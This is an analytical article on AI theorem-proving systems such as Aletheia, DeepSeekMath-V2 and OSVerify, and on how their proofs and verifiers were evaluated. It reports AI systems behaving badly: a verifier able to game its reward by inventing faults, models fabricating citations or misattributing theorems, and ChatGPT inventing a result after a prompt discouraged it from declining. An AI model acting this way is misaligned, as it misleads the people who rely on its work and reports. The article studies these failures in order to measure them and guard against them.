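One remedy is to forbid such lines, as DeepMind's FirstProof prompt does with its rule on citations. The agent Rethlas has to quote the full statement of every outside result it uses, which gives a checker text to compare with the claim where there would otherwise be a gap. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a case where the rule backfired. Rethlas needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, which it could not reproduce in full, so it cited a survey instead. The survey's version lacked the assertion that the proof needed.

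### A trained verifier, and a check on the verifier

DeepMind hasn't said whether Aletheia's Verifier owes its skill to prompts alone or to special training. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how a verifier can be trained. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs for them, and paid experts to grade a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's grade, with larger rewards for closer predictions.

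A verifier can earn this reward by correctly predicting that a proof deserves 0 while listing faults that don't exist. Revising the proof to fix those faults would not help. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults in the verifier's report exist and justify the grade, and they multiplied its score into the verifier's reward. The average quality score of reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. However, the meta-verifier itself assigned those quality scores, so part of the rise could reflect its biases rather than better reports.

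The meta-verifier also made new training data easier to produce. For each new proof, the team ran many verifications and kept only the complaints that most meta-verifications confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human graders entirely, and in the team's spot checks its results agreed well with experts' judgments.

In the mode that uses the most compute, a single final model both writes and checks proofs. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 checks of each, revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if one passes all 64 checks. Experts confirmed full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, they gave the model 118 points out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that the model could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs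 when it failed to solve a problem. Contest problems are a favourable setting because their proofs are short and use well-known theorems. Still, one model can both write and check proofs successfully when its training includes checking.

### How well do models grade proofs?

OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built, splits checking into two jobs. An error proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each of its halves and quarters. Its job is to catch as many errors as possible, so false alarms don't matter much at this stage. An error validator then uses the full solution to classify each suspected error as imaginary, minor or serious. One confirmed serious error is enough to reject the solution.

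The team compared this with simpler ways of using the same model. They let each method reject at most 5% of valid solutions and measured how many invalid ones it rejected. They used an older, weaker model to imitate problems at the edge of a system's ability.

| Method, with gpt-oss-120b | Putnam solutions | Hard2Verify, a set of expert-marked solutions | FirstProof solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
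| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means that the single judgment rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass everything. Adding more votes soon stopped helping, and OSVerify beat voting on the FirstProof solutions at every computing budget the team tried. The improvement therefore comes from how OSVerify uses its computation.

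The same results give reason for caution about research proofs, because even the trained validator passed nearly 38% of the invalid FirstProof solutions. The team also chose each method's rejection threshold using the solutions it was testing, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they should, and only 35 of those solutions were valid. However, Nie and colleagues want to keep rare good proofs for human reviewers. Aletheia's designers would rather lose a good proof than return a bad one, and a stricter threshold would have passed fewer invalid solutions.

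With a stronger model, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

Other grading studies show that results depend heavily on the conditions. The automatic proof grader in Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) receives a reference solution and marking guidelines along with the proof, yet the team still relied on human experts for its main results. Aletheia's Verifier has no reference solution for an open problem. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best open models match frontier models at pass-or-fail grading for 1–10% of the cost. It also found that requiring unanimous approval makes accepted proofs more trustworthy, while a majority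 vote accepts more of the good ones.

Disagreement among human graders limits all such measurements. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts who graded the same contest proof from 0 to 7 came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Research-level work is harder to judge. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts graded answers to the same 18 questions. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of comparisons, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%.

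### Shared blind spots

The main objection to Aletheia's design is that it uses one family of models to generate, verify and revise proofs. If Gemini treats a false lemma as true, the Generator may use it and the Verifier may approve it. The loop makes this problem worse because it rejects wrong proofs whose errors the Verifier can detect and keeps trying, so the wrong proofs that reach a user are mostly those with errors the Verifier can't detect.

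Lu and colleagues have the broadest evidence that such blind spots exist. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, having each model check its own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from other families. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the solver's answers overall. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Reasoning training made models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other families, but also more likely to accept their own errors.

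Reasoning models already check their work as they write, so the errors that remain are the ones they found hard to see. This may explain part of the pattern without any bias towards their own work. The answers were also mostly short and easy to score, unlike proofs. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a cleaner test, using questions about medical images. Six models each judge the wrong answers of all six. A statistical model accounts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each writer's errors are, which isolates any extra leniency towards a model's own errors. DeepMind could run the same test with wrong proofs from Gemini and its competitors, but it has not published one.

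The simplest reply to the objection is to give the checker a different prompt and a clean start. In Rethlas, a fresh verifier sees only the proof and its references. Liu compares this to a journal referee, who has no stake in the proof. But unlike a fresh copy of the same model, a referee also has a different education from whoever wrote the proof. Song found only a small difference between old and new sessions, so there is little reason to expect much from a clean start alone.

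A model with different training might find errors that the original model misses. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, though, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was no improvement on the original model. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also notes that weaker verifiers tend to accept flawed solutions from stronger models, so a weaker model can be a poor choice of reviewer.

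Adversarial checkers, which go looking for a fault, are more promising, but something still has to judge what they find. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a third judged. On puzzles that ask for the rule behind a set of grids, in at least 89% of the judge's false acceptances it adopted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's own examples, without testing the rule on the grid held back for that purpose. DeepMind's FirstProof prompt guards against this by requiring an independent analysis.

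A recent case suggests that the method of checking can matter more than the choice of model. Liu and two colleagues had used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, which makes a model search the proof piece by piece, then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped to build OSVerify and chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

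## What research problems demand, and what search tools fix

A checker can reject a proof that misuses a theorem, but the rejection doesn't give the Generator a theorem that would work. Aletheia can look for one with Google Search and web browsing. Feng and colleagues contrast bounded Olympiad problems with research, where a mathematician has to combine published results to answer "broader, open-ended questions". "Open-ended" can mean at least four things, and search tools help mainly with one of them.

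### Four meanings of "open-ended"

Sometimes nobody knows the answer to a research problem. Olympiad contestants know a solution exists because the organisers already have one, but someone working on a conjecture can't be sure that it is true, or that current methods could settle it. Even the label "open" is loose: according to Feng and colleagues' Erdős report, in Bloom's database it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

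The answer to a research problem can also depend on a large literature. Olympiad problems take ingenuity, but their solutions use only standard theorems from the school curriculum. Even Olympiad medallists usually need years of postgraduate study before they can do research.

Research problems also demand longer arguments. An Olympiad solution usually fills a few pages, while a research paper often fills dozens, so there are more places for errors. If each step of a proof independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 20-step proof has an 82% chance of being right, and a 200-step proof only 13%.

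Finally, an Olympiad problem states exactly what to find or prove, but a research question may be open to interpretation. One problem in *First Proof Second Batch* asked for "a combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, meaning a family of objects that the coefficients count. One can contrive such a family for any list of whole numbers, so a referee has to judge whether the proposed one is natural enough to be an answer.

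A problem can be open-ended in one of these ways and not in the others:

| Problem | Answer known beforehand? | Background needed | Length of solution | Meaning fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problem | Yes | School theorems | A few pages | Yes |
| FM-Grad-011, a PhD-level exercise discussed below | Yes | Probability and statistical physics | Under three pages | Yes |
| FirstProof problem, February 2026 | Yes, by its authors | Specialised research | At most five pages | Usually |
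| Erdős problem marked "open" | Often not | Varies | Varies | Not always |

DeepMind uses "open-ended" in more than one sense. In the main paper's discussion of tools, it means that a problem depends on the literature. In the Erdős report, it means that the question isn't fixed, which is one reason the team could not mark 12 of Aletheia's answers right or wrong. Luong and Mirrokni write of "more complex, open-ended challenges" in science, engineering and business, where it seems to mean little more than unlike contest problems. The word does not appear in the abstract of the main paper's first version, which is clearer and names a vast literature and long proofs as the two new demands of research.

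Search helps with the literature and can reveal that a supposedly open problem already has an answer. It helps much less with long arguments, where most errors are in the model's own steps, or with vague questions, which Aletheia tends to interpret in whichever way is easiest to answer.

### From invented papers to misquoted ones

To use a search tool, a model writes a query. The harness runs it and adds the results to the text the model reads next. With a browsing tool, the model can then open and read a page. Aletheia has both tools, but Feng and colleagues don't say which of its three subagents can search. This would be useful to know, because the Generator could use search to find a theorem it needs, and the Verifier could use it to check whether a cited theorem exists.

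The team reports that without tools, the model often made things up, mostly false citations but also some calculations. Giving it internet access was not enough to fix this. After the team trained it extensively to use tools, citations with made-up titles or authors became much rarer. The errors that remained were subtler, such as citing a real paper for a result it doesn't contain.

DeepMind hasn't published the training method or explained why access alone failed. One plausible reason is that a model recalls false information the same way it recalls true information, so without training it has no cue to look anything up. It may also run a search, find a promising title and never open the paper. Training that rewards correct use of sources could discourage both habits.

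In their blog post, Luong and Mirrokni credit search and browsing with "preventing spurious citations and computational inaccuracies", a stronger claim than the paper makes. Feng and colleagues report only a substantial reduction in the most obvious false citations, and they list hallucination among Aletheia's remaining weaknesses. They write that even with search, the model tends to fabricate or misrepresent results from real papers to claim a solution.

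### An invented paper on pretzel knots

The main paper gives one example of each kind of citation error. In the first, a model without search had to prove or disprove that the pretzel knot P(−3, 5, 13) has infinite order in the smooth concordance group. This knot consists of three twisted pairs of strands, joined at the top and bottom. Two knots are concordant if they form the two ends of a smooth tube in four-dimensional space. A knot has infinite order if tying copies of it one after another in the same loop never produces a knot concordant to an unknotted loop, no matter how many copies are used.

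The model's proof relied on Theorem 3.1 of a nonexistent paper, "Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of some pretzel knots", cited as C. Livingston and S. Naik, *Algebraic & Geometric Topology*, 2013, pages 1115–1124.

*Ozsváth-Szabó and Rasmussen invariants of doubled knots*, a real paper by Livingston and Naik, closely resembles the invented one. It studies knots made by running two parallel strands along another knot and clasping them together. The same journal received it in February 2006, seven years before the date on the invented paper. Its theorems are numbered 1 to 4, so it has no Theorem 3.1. The model apparently kept the authors, the journal and most of the title, and changed the type of knot to suit the question.

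The invented title is also mathematically sensible. The invariants in it are whole numbers attached to knots, and Livingston and Naik list the properties that would make them useful here. The number for several knots tied in a row is the sum of their separate numbers, and any knot concordant to the plain loop has the number 0. If the pretzel knot had the number 1, five copies would have the number 5, and no number of copies would add up to 0, so the knot would have infinite order. The remaining step is to calculate the number for this particular knot. The invented theorem presumably supplied that, so a reader who accepted the citation would be accepting nearly the whole proof.

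### A real paper without the theorem

The second example comes from a model trained to use tools. The question was whether a certain ratio grows without limit for almost all whole numbers n. With the divisors of n listed in order of size, the ratio is the number of neighbouring pairs that share no factor greater than 1, divided by the number of different primes that divide n. For 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) qualify, and two primes divide 12, so the ratio is 3/2.

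The model relied on "a classical result by Galambos (1976)". According to the model, almost all whole numbers have a list of prime factors in which, from some fixed position onwards, each prime is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. Galambos's paper, *The sequences of prime divisors of integers*, is real, but Feng and colleagues report that it doesn't contain this result.

The result is also false as the model stated it. Suppose the property is meant to hold from the fourth prime factor onwards. Every multiple of 210 has 2, 3, 5 and 7 as its four smallest prime factors, and 7 is less than 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, so the property fails. These multiples make up 1/210 of all whole numbers, but "almost all" allows only exceptions whose share shrinks to zero. The same argument works for any later position, using a longer product of the first few primes.

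A title search would immediately show that the pretzel-knot paper doesn't exist, but a search for Galambos's title finds a real article on the right subject, which makes the citation look more trustworthy than it is. To catch the error, a checker has to read the article and confirm that something is missing from it, or test the claim directly, as above. Training for tool use therefore removed the errors that were easiest to detect, so finding that each paper in the bibliography exists is little reassurance that Aletheia has cited it correctly.

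These are two chosen examples and don't show how often either error occurs. Feng and colleagues report a "substantial reduction" in false citations but give no counts from before or after the training.

### Citations in later systems

Referees have since graded the citations of other AI systems on research problems. First Proof, the project that set the FirstProof questions, tested four systems, none of them Aletheia, in its second batch, published in June 2026. One problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles both based their proofs on two lemmas credited to published work. The referees found neither lemma in the cited sources. They also constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas, so citing it was the same kind of error as the Galambos citation. Several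 of the harnesses' citations in this batch failed even though the harnesses tried to check them.

Another system, ProofCouncil, did well on the same problem but missed that its main tool, after a small change, was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-studied problem about sums of numbers. That connection could have led it to a theorem by Alexey Pokrovskiy that settles the question for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but a search engine is of limited use to a system that can't name what it has found.

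Results improved in the third batch. First Proof (2026) announced in October that frontier models now cite the literature substantially better, but referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model, had adequate citations in 7 of 10. Both had web search, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The grades also cover failures to credit earlier work, so they aren't rates of false citation. They suggest that a stronger model with search still has trouble using sources properly, and that a harness can help.

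### Why Python made little difference

DeepMind also let the model run Python code, expecting this to reduce calculation errors, but the improvement was marginal. Feng and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already good at these calculations, so further gains may require more specialised tools than ordinary code execution.

DeepMind's explanation is plausible, since calculation errors were the smaller problem to begin with. Another possible reason, compatible with the first, is that much of the calculation in a research proof is symbolic and covers infinitely many cases, so a short program can only spot-check it. DeepMind doesn't publish the error counts that would help decide between the two.

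### A problem where search helped

DeepMind has published only one exercise, FM-Grad-011, from FutureMath Basic, its internal benchmark of PhD-level exercises. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia solved the exercise using the search tool, while Gemini Deep Think made little progress.

The problem has N particles, each in one of q states, where q is at least 3. Each arrangement has a score U, which is the number of ordered pairs of particles in the same state, divided by 2N. Z is the sum of e^(βU) over all arrangements, so a larger β gives more weight to arrangements with more such pairs. The task is to find the largest β for which (1/N) log Z approaches β/(2q) + log q as N grows.

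Physicists call this the mean-field Potts model, but the problem never uses the name. Aletheia's solution recognises the model and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Write pₖ for the share of particles in state k. Each set of shares contributes to Z through its score and through the number of arrangements that produce it. For large N the biggest contribution dominates, so the limit is the maximum of F = (β/2) Σ pₖ² − Σ pₖ log pₖ. The first term rewards agreement and the second rewards disorder.
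2. If all the shares equal 1/q, then F is exactly β/(2q) + log q. The question is therefore how large β can be before some uneven set of shares does better.
3. At any maximum the shares take at most two different values. Aletheia cites a 2005 paper by Costeniuc, Ellis and Touchette for the further fact that an uneven maximum has one large share and q − 1 equal small ones. This leaves a single unknown, the size of the large share.
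4. The uneven maximum draws level with the even one when the large share is (q − 1)/q. This gives β = 2(q − 1)/(q − 2) × log(q − 1).

With three states, the critical value is 4 log 2, or about 2.77. At that value, even shares of 1/3 each and uneven shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 both give F ≈ 1.561. Just above the critical value, the uneven shares give the larger F, so the favoured arrangement jumps from even to uneven. This jump is the phase transition, an abrupt change like the freezing of water.

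A few lines of Python could confirm the numbers for three states, but they couldn't establish for every q the fact that Aletheia took from the 2005 paper. That paper is called *Complete analysis of phase transitions and ensemble equivalence for the Curie–Weiss–Potts model*, which is another name for the same model, so Aletheia may also have found the final formula there. DeepMind doesn't show the searches. Either way, recognising the model made the problem searchable, a step ProofCouncil failed to take with its conjecture.

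The solution also leaves some of the checking to the reader. Its last step uses the phrase "one can verify algebraically" in place of the algebra showing that no other share works. The answer is right, but a Verifier had to accept that line, and it might accept "standard theorems imply" in the same way in a proof where the theorems don't apply.

The comparison with Deep Think doesn't isolate the effect of search. Feng and colleagues switched off Deep Think's tools when they tested it at different amounts of computation. If Deep Think's attempt at FM-Grad-011 came from those tests, Aletheia had two advantages over it, the search tool and the loop. A run of Aletheia without search, or of Deep Think with it, would show which mattered on this problem, but DeepMind has published neither.

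## Declining to answer, and the FirstProof test

Aletheia declines to answer when it returns no solution instead of a doubtful one. Two numbers describe how a system with this option performs. One is the share of problems it answers, and the other is its conditional accuracy, the score on only those problems. If an unanswered problem earns nothing, then

overall score = share answered × conditional accuracy.

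For two benchmarks, DeepMind has published both the share of problems Aletheia answered and its score on those problems. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia answered 29 of 30 Olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those, which gives its overall score of 93% (29/30 × 96%). The graders must have given partial credit, because no whole number of perfect solutions out of 29 rounds to 96%. On the PhD-level exercises of FutureMath Basic, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% and scored over 82% on those. If we take these two limits as exact, its overall score is about 49%.

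An overall score doesn't show how many wrong proofs a system produces, which matters a great deal to whoever has to check them. Suppose two systems are given the same 100 exercises, and each solution is simply right or wrong. If the first answers all 100, the second answers 60, and each gets 49 right, both score 49%, but the first produces 51 wrong proofs and the second only 11. An expert with little time would much prefer the second system, which is why DeepMind was willing to give up some solved problems for reliability.

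Conditional accuracy can also be misleading, because a system that attempted only the easiest exercise could score 100%. The figure means little without the share of problems answered. At 82%, an expert still has to read every proof closely, because the incorrect ones aren't marked.

### Ten questions with encrypted answers

Unlike the exercises in FutureMath Basic, the FirstProof questions came from eleven mathematicians outside DeepMind. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set out to learn whether AI systems can solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They took the name from baking, where the first proof is when the whole batch of dough rises before the baker shapes the loaves.

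Each question came from the research of an organiser, who had solved it in roughly five pages or less and had never put the answer online or presented it in a talk. Most were lemmas, small results used to prove a larger theorem. The organisers first tried about 20 questions on public models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer. With one attempt per question, the best public systems struggled with many of the rest. The organisers released the final ten on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline eight days later.

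Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that the list was not a benchmark, since ten questions are too few and they had set no grading scheme. The rules required a system to work autonomously, without human mathematical ideas, but left unclear whether a reviewer could ask it to clarify a step or whether experts could pick the best of many attempts. Feng and colleagues thought the rules allowed picking, but noted that it gives a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in five will produce at least one correct proof in ten attempts 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. If an expert then picks out a correct proof, the model looks far more reliable than it is.

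### Two agents and their verdicts

DeepMind's team pasted each question into Aletheia exactly as the organisers had written it, and nobody intervened before the final output. Agent A used the February 2026 base model, and agent B used the January one. Every solution then went through the extra automatic check described earlier. The team emailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 pm Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the deadline.

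For each problem, at least two academic mathematicians gave independent verdicts. Some of these mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google. The team counted a solution as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

| Problem | Agent A | Agent B | Preferred solution | Experts who called it correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | No answer | – | – |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | A | 4 of 4 |
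| 3 | No answer | No answer after the extra check | – | – |
| 4 | No answer | No answer | – | – |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | A | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | No answer | No answer | – | – |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct | B | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, but disputed | B | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | A | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | B | 2 of 2 |

(For problems 2 and 5, the text of DeepMind's report mentions three experts where its summary table has four.)

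Agent A returned six proofs, four of them correct. Agent B also returned six, five of them correct if problem 8 counts, which brings the total to nine out of twelve, a conditional accuracy of 75%. The loop alone probably did slightly worse, because agent B's Verifier had also passed a proof of problem 3 that the extra check rejected. These samples are too small to estimate the underlying rate precisely. For four correct out of six, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%.

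DeepMind's headline result was six problems solved out of six answered, but it depends on people as well as on the two agents. The agents' verdicts differed on problems 5, 7 and 8, so choosing between them at random would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to name a preferred solution for each problem, which they did in the email, before the official solutions came out. They were also somewhat lucky with problem 7, because they thought both proofs were probably wrong and preferred the one they were less sure was wrong.

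The people checking the proofs also made mistakes. Before the deadline, the team had rated nine of the two agents' proofs, and it later changed three of those ratings. One had come from a miscommunication. Another was for agent A's proof of problem 8, which all three experts had called correct after a quick look, but they found gaps when they read it more closely. If specialists can miss gaps on a quick read, checking a doubtful proof properly takes more of their time than a count of wrong proofs suggests.

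### The split over problem 8

Problem 8 starts with a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space, with exactly four faces meeting at every corner. Each face is Lagrangian, meaning that a certain way of measuring area gives zero everywhere on it. The question is whether one can always smooth the corners and edges while keeping the surface Lagrangian. Agent B's proof smooths the corners first, then extends the smoothing along the edges.

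Seven mathematicians assessed it, four specialists and three from neighbouring areas. Three specialists and two of the others called it correct, while one from each group called it incomplete. None found an error, but most thought the later steps were vague. They essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether filling in those steps counts as a minor revision.

*First Proof Second Batch* describes a sharper test that the organisers later gave referees for such cases. A referee in doubt was to count a revision as minor if a mathematician in the field could make the correction so reliably that nobody would need to review it. Nobody has published verdicts on agent B's proof based on that test.

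### The Euler characteristic error in problem 7

Problem 7 concerns a certain type of infinite group and closed manifolds, which are compact and have no boundary. The question is whether such a group can be a closed manifold's fundamental group if the manifold's universal cover is also "acyclic" over the rationals. The group is a uniform lattice that contains an element of order two, meaning an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The universal cover is the manifold with all its loops unrolled, as an endless line is a circle unrolled. Every element of the group except the identity moves every point of the cover. "Acyclic" means that the cover has no holes that homology with rational numbers can detect, so by that measure it looks like a single point.

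Both of agent A's arguments depended on a claim about the Euler characteristic. For a surface divided into finitely many corners, edges and faces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For the surface of a cube, it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Swapping every point of the cube's surface with the opposite point is an operation of order two that leaves no point in place. It pairs up the corners, the edges and the faces, so the Euler characteristic must be even.

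Agent A claimed that this holds for every manifold. If it did, problem 7 would be easy. A space with the same homology as a point has an odd Euler characteristic, so no operation of order two could move all its points, and the answer would be no.

But pairing off the pieces only works when there are finitely many, and the universal cover in problem 7 has infinitely many. Homology still gives it an Euler characteristic, but that number no longer has to be even. For example, the sphere in infinite-dimensional space has Euler characteristic 1, yet swapping opposite points moves every point. Agent A had applied a true theorem where one of its conditions did not hold, as in the earlier example of a continuous function and its missing endpoints. The organisers point out this fallacy in their comments on the problem.

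Agent A's Verifier missed the error, which remained after the extra check rewrote the proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating a precise disproof, because explicit counterexamples are scarce online and the model hadn't learned any. Mathematicians working on this problem usually assume that the groups can be written as groups of matrices, which isn't true of all such groups. A checker could easily object to that assumption. It would then be right to reject agent A's proof, but for a bad reason, and could also reject agent B's correct proof, which makes the same assumption.

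Agent B avoided the trap by studying a map between two compact spaces, one built from the manifold and the other from the lattice. The map's degree is roughly the number of times the first space wraps around the second. The element of order two forces the degree to be even, but a deep theorem forces it to be 1 or −1, so the manifold can't exist.

Problem 7 took roughly ten times more computation than any problem before it. The other five answered problems also took more than Erdős problem 1051, though that earlier run used a different base model.

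### A misread question and a missed rule

Problem 5 was to define a version of the "slice filtration", which sorts certain objects in topology into layers, and to prove a test for how far up the layers an object lies. Experts found the wording ambiguous. Agent B used an archaic meaning of "slice filtration", and the reviewers recorded a misinterpretation without checking the rest of the mathematics. A separate Verifier may not help much with this kind of mistake, because it gets the same ambiguous question and, if it interprets the term the same way, will approve a sound proof of the wrong statement.

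The extra check also missed faults that need no judgment to find. Agent A's proof of problem 2 cites two papers by Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika without the exact statement numbers that the check's prompt required, yet the check marked it correct with no changes needed. Feng and colleagues added the missing numbers in a remark and called the proof otherwise flawless. They concede that many of their solutions break the citation rule, but argue that they meet the standards mathematicians apply in practice.

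Two of the team's researchers solved problem 10 without Aletheia, by sampling several outputs from the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think and combining the best parts. The resulting method was as efficient as agent A's and took much less computation to find, but people chose which parts to use.

### No official marks, and OpenAI's entry

The organisers never graded the February solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* describes the first round as an informal experiment in which they did not verify that any system had worked autonomously and left correctness to discussion in an online forum. Mohammed Abouzaid, the lead organiser, confirmed that DeepMind's solutions existed before the deadline, but not that they were correct. The score of six is therefore DeepMind's own count, based on the judgments of experts it consulted.

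Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that anyone assessing an AI system's research should look at the whole recorded workflow, including the resources used, the human interventions and the review history. DeepMind published its prompts and outputs and explained how people were involved, but its report doesn't include actual costs or the candidates that the Verifier rejected. Those candidates would show whether Aletheia declined problems 1, 3, 4 and 6 because it had no good proof or because the Verifier rejected one.

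OpenAI ran a model that was still in training and posted attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that five of them (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) have a high chance of being correct. The company had also expected its attempt at problem 2 to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

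People were more involved in OpenAI's entry than in DeepMind's. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The Sociable quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

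The two entries show how declining to answer can both help and hurt. A mathematician reading OpenAI's ten attempts in February had to work out which half to trust, whereas all six of DeepMind's preferred solutions had majority support. But OpenAI probably solved problems 4 and 6, on which both of DeepMind's agents returned nothing, so those problems were within reach of an AI system at the time, at least with some human help. The comparison can't show which company had the better model, because the two used human judgment so differently.

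### The later rounds

After February, First Proof began running every system itself, with no human input, and accepting only public models and harnesses whose code it can publish. Aletheia, whose code DeepMind has not released, would not have qualified. Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The referee reports are public.

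| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | None by the organisers | About 30 referees, double-blind | About 30 referees, double-blind |
| Penalty for wrong answers | None | None | Negative scores |
| A leading result | Aletheia, 6 of 10 by DeepMind's count | ProofCouncil, 6 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |
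| Cost of that result | Not published | $3,186 | $1,888 |

In June, two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A solution passed if it was rated essentially flawless or in need of minor revisions. The four systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, with one missing because of a technical failure, and only 17 passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems for $117 in total. ProofCouncil passed on six and might well have passed on a seventh without the technical failure. First Proof later credited it with seven.

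In that round, OpenAI supplied a prompt that discouraged ChatGPT from declining, telling it to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". On problem 4, in geometry, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. ProofCouncil made some real progress on the same problem and wrote clearly that it had not proved the main result. Both submissions got the same rating, a rejection, so the ratings did not reward admitting failure.

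First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers in October. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses four points, the chance has to be above 80%. This rule rewards a system with a good verifier, because the system can identify and withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

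First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including GPT-6 Astra on its own and a harness from Anthropic called Siege. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil answered nine. At least one system answered each problem correctly, apart from faults in citation and exposition. The problems differed from February's, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. But the limit on the length of the human proofs had more than doubled, and public systems now solved more of the problems than either company had claimed in February with unreleased systems.

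Despite the penalty for wrong answers, every solution submitted by Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, contained major errors. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run.

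## The run on 700 Erdős problems

Two months before FirstProof, Aletheia worked on 700 Erdős problems. FirstProof's organisers knew that each of their ten questions had a short proof, but not every Erdős problem was known to have one. Some had answers in old papers, some may be beyond any current method, and some turned out to differ from the questions Paul Erdős had meant to ask.

### Bloom's database

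Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in more than 1,000 papers and in letters to mathematicians. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 for private use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom put a couple of hundred on a website, hoping modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. By January 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 as solved.

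A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved, because an online search can easily miss a published solution. A paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős, or state the result in the vocabulary of another field. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about problem 339, which looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT pointed to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported. An AI system that answers an "open" problem may have repeated an old result, or solved something that no expert had seriously tried.

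### From 700 prompts to 13 answers

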